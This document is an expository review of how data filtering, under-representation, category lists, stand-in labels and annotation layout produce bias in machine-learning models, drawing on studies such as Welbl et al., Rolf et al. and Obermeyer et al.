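Researchers have studied toxicity filters in a controlled training experiment. These filters learn from annotators' labels, so if annotators misread a dialect as rude, the filter can remove text in that dialect.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the standard version of C4 and on three filtered versions. The filtered versions excluded documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest cut-off left 22% of the documents.

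Filtering reduced toxic output, as intended. The researchers had each model continue the same harmless prompts 25 times. With the standard model, 44% of the prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective rated as probably toxic. With the strictest filter, 17% did. Human raters also found the output less toxic.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting text by or about some groups, as measured by their loss (higher is worse). The standard model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in the English of white Americans (4.77), and filtering raised the first by more than the second. Filtering also created new differences. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well (3.414 and 3.412), while the filtered models did worse on the sentences about actresses. Text about Hispanic Americans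 had the lowest loss of any ethnic group under the standard model, but filtering raised its loss the most.

Filtering changes who is in the data partly because toxicity classifiers react to words for identities. The classifier Perspective still rated some continuations from the most strictly filtered model as toxic. Of these, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters found most of the high-scoring continuations harmless.

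The models differed only in their training data, so the filters very probably caused these changes. The strictest version of C4 was also much smaller, which may have contributed. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, but they did not test a version cut at random to the same size. More importantly, loss does not directly measure how well a model serves people. In human ratings of tweet continuations, the strictest filter reduced average toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for other prompts. Speakers of the dialect therefore got a less abusive model that was worse at predicting their language, and whether that is a good exchange depends on what the model is for.

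Filtering for quality is no substitute for filtering for toxicity. In the benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters flagged. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filtering made trained models produce more toxic text. Toxicity filtering made them produce less, but also made them worse at recognising it. Some developers use one kind of filter in place of the other. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, did not filter FineWeb-Edu for toxicity because they considered that dataset already filtered. This may be safe for an education filter, but the results for other quality filters are a reason to check.

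### Filtering pictures and their captions

Developers of image models usually want to discard pictures whose captions don't match, and a common tool for this is CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP learned from English text, so it can score accurate captions in other languages too low. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of a large image collection, found that filtering with CLIP increased the over-representation of Western regions and languages. This effect was smaller among English captions, but it sometimes remained.

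Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested the effect on models. They trained the same kind of model on a random sample of English pairs, on pairs chosen by CLIP, and on pairs chosen by a filter of their own. Each set had five billion pairs, so a shortage of data cannot explain the differences. These were the error rates at the end of training:

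| Tasks | Random sample | CLIP filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks, mostly Western | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural diversity | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |

A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would have chosen the CLIP filter and missed a much larger loss in the diversity average. That average includes tasks such as guessing the region where a photograph was taken, on which the CLIP filter raised errors from 55.8% to 63.7%. Errors in recognising ordinary objects rose less, and not mainly outside the West. They rose from 7.9% to 8.4% for photographs from Africa and from 5.2% to 6.0% for those from Europe.

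Contrary to the usual expectation, the CLIP filter raised the error rate more for objects in the richest homes (from 34.3% to 37.8%) than for objects in the poorest (from 67.0% to 67.9%). The gap between rich and poor narrowed because the model got worse for the rich. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge about places, but much weaker evidence that it makes image models less accurate for poor people in particular.

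### Keeping the benefits at a lower cost

Training on everything would not be neutral either, given how much spam Zhang and colleagues found in raw Chinese web text. Filtering also makes models better at what developers usually measure. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) cites a report by FineWeb-Edu's makers that a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on their filtered data did better on three sets of exam-style questions than models trained on unfiltered collections. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an education filter for Arabic kept 137 billion words and a looser filter kept 171 billion. The model trained on the smaller set was more accurate across ten benchmarks.

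Deas and colleagues point out that such benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language. Developers who tune a filter on them will see the gains but miss the losses for speakers of the dialect. Testing on the dialect when choosing a filter would be an easy remedy, and would also supply the missing evidence about quality filters.

Developers can also filter a model's output instead of its training data. Welbl and colleagues had a second classifier check up to four continuations and return an acceptable one. This reduced the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest training filter. The estimated damage to prediction was small and similar across groups. They warn that loss is a poor way to detect harm from this kind of filter, since even a filter that rejected every mention of actresses would barely change the loss. Three output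 filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested also flagged women more often than men in their set of sentences.

Developers can also partly make up for scarce data by repeating it. Wang and colleagues raised each of seven rare languages, including Telugu and Swahili, from under 0.3% of the picture-caption pairs to 1%. Errors in matching pictures with captions in those languages fell from 75.0% to 70.1%, while errors in the common languages rose by only 0.3 points. Repetition would be riskier for African American Language. If half of the text in the dialect doesn't come from native speakers, repeating it would also repeat the imitations, so Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers in choosing the sources.

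When a filter works badly on a language, dataset developers can train a new one. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes doing this after the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained only on English, proved unreliable on Portuguese.

Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish, with each word list, how often it flags different groups. Developers are instead disclosing less about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe harm filters vaguely or not at all. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, for example, did not mention any. Outsiders could calculate the blocklist's effect on C4 only because the versions with and without it are both public.

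## When too few examples of a group lead to more errors

Crawlers and filters can leave a group with only a small share of a training set, and models sometimes make more mistakes for that group as a result. In some recent experiments, however, researchers removed every example of a group from the training data and saw little change in how well the model worked for it.

### How a model can serve a small group badly

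Training usually minimises the average error over all examples. If a group makes up 5% of the examples, cutting its error rate by 10 percentage points lowers the average by half a point. Cutting everyone else's error rate by just over half a point would lower the average by the same amount, so mistakes on the small group have little influence on the finished model.

A model can make more errors on a small group because it has too few examples to learn from. If only 20 X-rays in a training set show a certain disease in children, chance features of those 20 images can mislead the model. These errors are random, and they shrink as developers add more children's X-rays.

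A group with few examples can also have a higher error rate because one shared model fits the majority's pattern. Suppose most members of a forum use a word as an insult 90% of the time, but a group that writes 5% of the comments containing the word uses it in a friendly way 90% of the time. A model given only the word has no information about who wrote it, so it makes the fewest errors by always labelling the word an insult. That label is wrong for 10% of the majority's comments, 90% of the group's and 14% overall. Adding more comments in the same proportions would not change this. A model that uses the whole comment might recognise the group's usage, but only if its training data included enough of the group's comments.

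Even a perfectly representative training set would not prevent this error, because a random sample of the forum would contain the same 5%, and the model would still answer "insult".

### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of data:

```
error_g ≈ a_g × n_g^(−p) + b_g × n^(−q) + c_g
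```

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the number from all groups. Researchers estimate the other quantities by training many models on subsets of different sizes. The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and covers what the model can learn only from that group. The second shrinks as the whole training set grows, because much of what a model learns from one group is useful for others. The constant c_g is the error that remains however much data the makers collect, for instance because some images are too blurred for anyone to read.

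This form can be derived mathematically in a simple case where two groups share a linear model and differ only in their baseline. The expected squared error for a group is then the noise in the data multiplied by (1 + 1/n_g), plus a term that shrinks with n. The 1/n_g appears because the model can estimate a group's baseline only from that group's own examples. It adds 10% to the error with ten examples and 0.1% with 1,000.

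This example uses invented numbers. For both a small group and everyone else, let a and b be 1, c be 0.05, and both exponents be 0.5.

| Training set | Small group's examples | Others' examples | Small group's error | Others' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,900 | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| 30,000 more examples, all from the others | 100 | 39,900 | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| Four times as many from everyone | 400 | 39,600 | 10.5% | 6.0% |
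| Same total, with 2,400 examples swapped | 2,500 | 7,500 | 8.0% | 7.2% |

Swapping 2,400 examples halves the small group's error and raises the others' by less than 0.2 points. This lowers the small group's error more than quadrupling the whole dataset does. Neither group's error falls below 5%, however much data is added.

Rolf and colleagues prove that minimising error for the population as a whole can require giving a small group a larger share of the training set than its share of the population. When the exponents are the same for every group, each group's best share is proportional to (population share × a_g)^(1/(p + 1)). In the example, the small group makes up 1% of the population, but its best share of the training set is 4.5%. Raising its share from 1% to 4.5% lowers its error to 10.7% and the overall error from 7.09% to 7.06%, because the first few hundred extra examples from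 a small group reduce overall error more than the last few hundred from a large one.

Rolf and colleagues also fitted the formula to five real datasets, this time letting the exponents differ between groups. In one, the model had to tell whether a picture showed something that moves by air or by land. Performance on animals depended almost entirely on the number of animal pictures, and vehicle pictures hardly helped. For predicting book ratings, course certificates and incomes, the size of the whole training set mattered more. With skin images, pictures of patients aged 55 or over improved performance on younger patients, but pictures of younger patients did almost nothing for performance on older ones.

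The benefit of extra data also varied. According to the fitted exponents, quadrupling a group's own examples would roughly halve the first term for animals but cut it by only a quarter for older skin patients.

These estimates are too uncertain for precise planning. The estimated error floor for reviews of fantasy books was practically zero, but its standard deviation was 0.72 stars on a five-star scale. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different values can fit the same results.

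### Experiments in which share mattered

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues ran an early controlled training experiment on this question in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained neural networks to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays from a public collection, varying the share of images from women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points while keeping the amount of data the same. The men's and women's sets had equal numbers of images for each disease, so differences in how often men and women fall ill could not explain the results.

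The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Models trained only on images of one sex did worse on the other. When one sex supplied 25% of the training images, the average AUC across diseases for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set.

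Models trained on balanced data did about as well for each sex as models trained only on that sex. Replacing half of the men's X-rays with women's therefore improved results for women without detectably worsening them for men. The pattern held for two other network designs and a second X-ray collection.

In a similar experiment with a fixed amount of data, Rolf and colleagues found lower thresholds. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the air-or-land pictures, and when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. At other proportions, error within each group could change considerably while overall error barely changed, so a developer who tracked only overall error would have missed those changes.

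### Experiments in which it mattered little

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared many more ways of dividing people and images into groups. They began with models trained on a random mix of a dataset, then retrained the last layer on 11 sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100%. The tasks were finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, classifying skin lesions and recognising toxic comments.

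For some groups, their share of the retraining data made no difference to accuracy. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same whether the retraining used only older patients or none. But accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower if the retraining included no images from that source. The starting models had already been trained on every group, which makes it less surprising that some shares had no effect. When the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the effect of a group's share was up to ten times as large, though it still varied greatly between groups.

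Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) challenge the usual assumption most directly in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data in five tabular and two medical-image datasets. They left the test data unchanged so they could still measure how well the models worked for that group, and they repeated each training run ten times. For comparison, they kept the group in the training data but changed some of its positive labels to negative.

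The table gives results from a shorter version of the study, *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*. The models had to pick out positive cases, such as people with high incomes or X-rays showing disease. Each number is the percentage of positive cases the model found in the advantaged group minus the percentage it found in the disadvantaged group. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes from the full data.

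| Task and groups | Full data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21* | 21* |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29* | 43* |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Local crime rate, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
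| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6* | 9* |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16* |

Removing four fifths of the group did not significantly change the gap in any dataset. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in two datasets and narrowed it in one. The X-ray gap also widened significantly, to 4 points, when just a fifth of the women were missing, but Ceccon and colleagues discuss only the effect of leaving women out completely.

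These results are good evidence that removing a group's examples does not necessarily widen the gap, but they do not show that the models worked well for the group. Several gaps were large from the start. Performance can also decline in both groups while the gap stays stable, and in the X-ray data the models found somewhat fewer positive cases in both sexes. Some results were also too noisy to reveal a moderate effect. The credit gap, for example, was 7 points with a standard deviation of 13.

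The comparison with wrong labels is uneven because changing a group's positive labels to negative directly trains the model to miss positive cases in that group, which is what the gap measures. Still, it is striking that changing a fifth of women's positive labels in the income data did as much damage as removing every woman.

Larrazabal and colleagues used the same X-ray collection and found worse performance for a sex that made up 25% of the training images, whereas Ceccon and colleagues found no significant change after removing 80% of the women. Both results can be right because the studies used different methods. Larrazabal and colleagues replaced the missing images with images of the other sex, kept the diseases balanced and measured each sex's performance separately. Ceccon and colleagues removed images without replacing them and measured the gap between the sexes. Both studies found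 that leaving women out entirely did harm.

### What determines whether share matters

Having few examples of a group seems to cause more errors when the model needs to learn something different for that group. Alloula and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that had to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the share of red digits in the retraining data hardly affected accuracy. But when the digits were grouped into those under 5 and those over 5, accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share fell, because knowing what a 2 looks like does not help a model recognise an 8.

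Real datasets rarely divide so neatly, so Alloula and colleagues measured how differently a model represents two groups. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which its last layer uses to choose an answer. Among images with the same correct label, the researchers compared these numbers between groups using a distance that is 0 if the numbers are distributed identically and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Their explanation, the *latent separation hypothesis*, is that the further apart the groups are, the more their shares of the training data should matter.

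They prove part of it. If the distance is ε, changing the groups' shares in the last layer's training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This guarantee is weak in practice, because the two groups of digits were 0.17 apart, which allows a change of 34 percentage points even if overall accuracy stays the same.

The better evidence is that the distance predicted the effect of share in all the real datasets. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Three more familiar explanations did not predict the effect consistently: how rare a group was in the starting model's data, how badly the starting model did on it, and how unevenly its labels were distributed. The researchers also tried to show that the distance was a cause by training a model to represent groups more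 similarly. This reduced the distance by about 13% and the effect of share from 0.01 to 0.00 on their scale, but the effect was already so small that the result adds little evidence.

The groups that differed most were usually defined by how the image was taken, such as the angle of an X-ray. Age, sex and ethnicity mattered less. Alloula and colleagues confirmed this with two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the retraining data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A hospital adapting such a model might therefore gain more from images taken with varied equipment and from varied angles than from equal numbers of men and women. However, the groupings were coarse, so a result for "white" and "non-white" patients could hide a problem for one ethnic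 group.

Larrazabal and colleagues' networks were trained on general photographs before any X-rays. The newer radiology models had already been trained on a huge number of X-rays, which may be why the balance of the later data mattered less. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

A group's error rate also depends on how hard its cases are. In the formula, a group with harder cases has a higher error floor, so it will have more errors even when the training set is balanced. Alloula and colleagues cite work by Claucich and others, who found that an even split between groups was not always the fairest and attributed this to differences in difficulty. Alloula and colleagues also cite two experiments in which performance on women's medical images stayed flat, and sometimes fell, as the women's share rose. A low score for a group therefore doesn't reliably show whether more of its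 data would help.

A small share of a large dataset can still contain many examples. The income data in Ceccon and colleagues' study come from a census dataset that Rolf and colleagues also used, with 10,771 women in its training set. Removing four fifths of them would leave more than 2,000, probably enough for a simple model with few inputs. That would explain why the gap barely changed until the last women were removed, and then more than doubled. A model that has to recognise thousands of words in an unfamiliar accent would presumably need far more examples.

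Adding data from other groups can even worsen a model's performance, which the formula does not allow for. Rolf and colleagues used skin images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images were benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Gaps in finished systems

Researchers can rarely retrain a commercial product, so they test whether it works equally well for different people. In the best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

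Rolf and colleagues report that companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their programs had failed, and that overall accuracy often also rose. This suggests that missing data was part of the problem, but a company under public pressure may improve its model in other ways at the same time.

Gaps by income are just as hard to interpret. Even without filtering, Wang and colleagues' image model misidentified objects from the poorest homes about twice as often as those from the richest. This gap has several possible causes, each needing a different remedy. Poor homes may be rare in the training pictures, photographs of them may be darker or more cluttered, and English captions may lack good names for some of the objects.

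*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) tested Apple's Siri and Google Assistant on people who had learned English as an additional language. The assistants' transcription accuracy varied with the speaker's first language. Five human experts transcribed one of the sets of recordings, and their accuracy showed no such bias. This makes it less likely that some accents are simply harder to understand. It does not show that the assistants were trained on too few examples of those accents, since their design could also be responsible.

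Not every test shows a clear disadvantage. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared three speech models' answers to people with six English accents, using another language model as the judge. LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness scores differed by 0.59 points between the best-served accent (southern British) and the worst-served (eastern European). For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between its best- and worst-served accents was only 0.14. When the judge instead picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

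A model can also perform better for the group expected to be at a disadvantage. Medical researchers long studied mainly men, but *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports better results for women.

### Reweighting and targeted collection

If developers can't collect new data, they can give rare examples more weight in training. *Importance weighting* applies Cortes and colleagues' correction for selection to whole groups. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the training set, so a group that makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the training set gets a weight of 10. This corrects for under-representation relative to the population, but it has no effect if the training set already matches the population, because every weight is then 1.

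Larger weights also can't add information. Giving each of 100 examples a weight of 25 gives them the influence of 2,500, but the model is still trained on only those 100 cases, and any oddities among them count 25 times as much. Repeating rare examples, as Wang and colleagues did with rare languages, has the same limitation.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error, whatever its share of the population. It reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did on the two image datasets that Rolf and colleagues used to compare the methods. It could also lower overall error when a group was very rare, for example when older patients made up less than a fifth of the skin images. Importance weighting had little effect on predictions of course certificates and incomes, and made predictions of book ratings worse. Both methods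 helped most when a group was close to absent and less once the training set had a good mix, but neither was as effective as having a good mix from the start.

Developers who collect new data have to decide whose data to collect. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample could guide that choice. They fitted their formula to 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, then used it to choose the mix of genres for a new training set of between 5,000 and 40,000 reviews. They wanted to minimise the error for whichever genre had the higher error. The recommended mix did this better than equal numbers of each genre or the population's proportions, without raising overall error.

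The advice varied widely with the pilot sample, however. Over ten repetitions, each with a different pilot sample, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for a set of 40,000. A developer would do better to collect data in several rounds and check the results after each than to follow a single forecast from a small sample.

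Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can also subject a group to more surveillance, or lead developers to take data without proper consent. The extra data will not solve the problem if the measurements themselves misrepresent the group.

It therefore makes sense to check whether a model performs poorly for a group before collecting thousands of training examples from it. Ceccon and colleagues recommend prioritising well-labelled test data from disadvantaged groups. If a model is wrong 10% of the time for a group, 400 randomly chosen test cases will measure that rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A developer could then train on different amounts of the group's existing data to see whether the error is still falling as data is added. Alloula and colleagues worry that companies could use findings like theirs as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalised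 groups, and this kind of test would make that excuse harder to defend.

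## How categories, stand-in labels and instructions shape what is recorded

A training set can contain plenty of examples of a group and still misrepresent it, because the labels may record something other than what the developers wanted to know. This can happen even when the annotators are careful and all agree. For example, they may all choose the same wrong answer if the right one is missing from the list of options.

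### The list of categories

If a labelling form makes annotators choose between "hateful" and "offensive", they cannot record that a comment is both, and a model trained on their labels will learn that hateful comments are not offensive. A 2017 collection of 25,000 tweets was labelled this way. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) thought the rule too restrictive, so in *Annotation Sensitivity* they relabelled 3,000 of the tweets and let annotators choose both answers. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, similarly object that labelling texts as "positive", "negative" or "neutral" leaves no place for irony or mixed feelings.

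ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, is a well-known example of a dataset that borrowed its categories from elsewhere. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to check the results. The workers saw one category with its definition and clicked on the pictures that matched. They could reject any picture, but nobody asked them whether the category made sense for photographs.

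The full version of ImageNet, released in 2011, had 21,841 categories, including 2,832 for people. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen describe a photo of a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern" and one of a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic".

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the people categories. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them as either offensive in themselves or, like "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", likely to offend when applied to a stranger. Online workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 for how easily each brought a picture to mind. Only 158 averaged 4 or more. "Vegetarian" and "policyholder" were among those that scored lower.

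Such categories still had pictures, partly because search engines tend to return the most distinctive pictures for a word. Most photographs of Bahamians don't reveal their nationality, so a search favours people in traditional costume. Each picture may be labelled correctly, but a model trained on them will associate Bahamians with traditional costume.

Yang and colleagues tested how well a model could learn such categories. They trained an image classifier on 143 of the inoffensive people categories, using 700 pictures of each. It correctly classified 63.8% of new pictures in the categories that people found easy to imagine and 53.0% in the others. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The model found visual patterns even in categories that have little to do with appearance. For "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, it was right 89% of the time, because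 the search results were heavily skewed towards old artefacts. Accuracy is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. For example, the model often confused two "bridegroom" categories in ImageNet that had almost the same definition. The experiment also did not test whether removing the doubtful categories would make models behave less stereotypically.

The official version released in 2021 kept only 158 of the people categories. This did not change existing models or copies of the old list. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, looked up the training data of 65 models in a popular software library and found that one had used the cleaned version and 24 had used the 2011 version. Most of the 65 were older than the cleaned version, but 20 were not. Many other projects use a 1,000-category subset that largely avoids the problem, since its only categories for people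 are "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player".

### Stand-in labels

Developers often have no record of what they want to predict, so they use a related measure they do have. One company wanted to help American health systems find patients who needed extra care, and trained its model to predict which patients would cost the most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for a care programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

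The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. The model did not use race as an input, and its labels came from insurance claims rather than anyone's opinion.

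To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
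| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Only the label changed, so this is strong evidence that the label caused the difference. A better-known result from the same study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a trained model. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

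The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for how ill someone is, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. If Black patients get less care, the count probably understates how ill they are, and even 26.7% may be too low. The study did not measure whether selecting different patients improved anyone's health.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the model predict a mixture of health and costs, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients with a given score fell by 84%.

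*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the cost label would have passed conventional validity checks, since cost is easy to measure reliably. Comparing several possible labels is more informative and may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the AEquity measure could identify the least biased of the three labels above using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

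Sometimes developers have no better label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that they can then improve a model by giving it *less* information. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the stand-in, X the inputs that two models share, and Z the extra inputs that only the fuller model has. Each model predicts the average value of Y′ given its inputs, and the difference between their squared errors on the true outcome is

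```
E[(full − Y)²] − E[(small − Y)²]
    = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(full, Y | X)]
```

where "full" and "small" are the two models' predictions, E is an average, Var is variance and Cov is covariance. The two variance terms together measure how much Z helps in predicting the stand-in, which is never less than zero. The fuller model therefore does worse on the true outcome if, among people with the same X, its predictions tend to fall as the true outcome rises. If the stand-in differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra inputs help as usual.

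Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on the hospital data. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 inputs and the other on only the 128 that described patients' current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For any number of places in the programme, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients. The data were synthetic records that imitated the real ones to protect privacy, so the size of the benefit in a real hospital is uncertain.

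### Cases that nobody examined

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. This does little harm if the bank decides using only information that the model also has. But suppose loan officers approve applicants with weak finances only if they make a good impression in an interview. Those applicants will probably repay more often than others with equally weak finances, so a model trained on their records without the interview notes will overestimate how often applicants with weak finances would repay. If the bank refuses everyone in a group, a model can't learn from the bank's records that some of them would have repaid.

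Another problem with police records is that people who were never stopped usually count as having done nothing wrong, so the label depends on where officers go. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing so. They also cite research that measured speeding with mobile phone data and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped.

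If police use a model trained on such records to decide where to patrol, its predictions will influence its future training data. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same population, and 5% of people in each carry an illegal weapon. Police stop 1,000 people at random each month, at first 600 in North and 400 in South. On average they find 30 weapons in North and 20 in South, so a model trained on the number of finds will rate North as 1.5 times as dangerous as South.

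If police divide the next month's stops in proportion to those finds, they will again make about 600 stops in North and 400 in South. The error persists, and each month's data appear to confirm that split. If they instead concentrate stops in the district that looks worse, the error grows. In this table, each month's ratio of stops is the square of the previous month's ratio of finds.

| Month | Stops in North | Stops in South | Average finds in North | Average finds in South |
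|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 962 | 38 | 48 | 2 |

By the fourth month, police find about 25 times as many weapons in North, although nothing about either district has changed. They still find 50 weapons a month in total, so the mistake doesn't show up in their overall success rate.

Dividing finds by stops would show that the rate is 5% in both districts. This works because the stops are random within each district. If officers stopped only people who looked suspicious to them, the rate would also depend on their judgement. Making few stops in South also makes the correction less reliable, since a rate estimated from 38 stops has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

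Even without feedback, uneven policing can mislead a model that predicts crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested for any new offence. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood can therefore give the higher risk score to the person who is less likely to offend.

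Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this with records of 25,918 felony arrest cases. Nobody knows who actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood made the model better at predicting offences if, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. Leaving it out made the model worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The best choice of inputs therefore depends on how neighbourhood relates to actual reoffending, which researchers cannot determine from arrest records.

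### Screens and the order of questions

When people do supply the labels, their answers depend on how developers ask. Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording and order of questions can change answers, especially answers about opinions. In 2022, Beck, Eckman and others tested whether this also applies to labelling tweets. These are the shares of tweets that annotators gave each label, as Kern and colleagues report them:

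| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

That study measured only labels. Kern and colleagues, a team that included the same researchers, then ran the larger five-layout experiment mentioned earlier, in which they also trained models. They randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to the layouts. Every annotator first read the same definitions and examples, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three judgements in each layout.

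The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested every model on labels from all five layouts for the remaining 750. The accuracies below are averages over ten training runs and give equal weight to tweets with and without the label.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
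|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

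Layout affected the labels in both experiments, but splitting the questions made "offensive" labels rarer in the first and more common in the second. In both, for any given way of splitting the task, annotators chose "hate speech" more often when that question came first.

Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators who see both options together may pick one and move on, or overthink the difference between them. The hate-speech button also came first on the single screen, and the experiment never reversed the button order, so it cannot separate these explanations.

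The effect on the models was modest but visible. The four models trained on split-screen labels made similar predictions of offensive language, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 between them (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The single-screen model's predictions agreed less with theirs, at 0.68 to 0.75. No layout stood out as clearly for hate speech.

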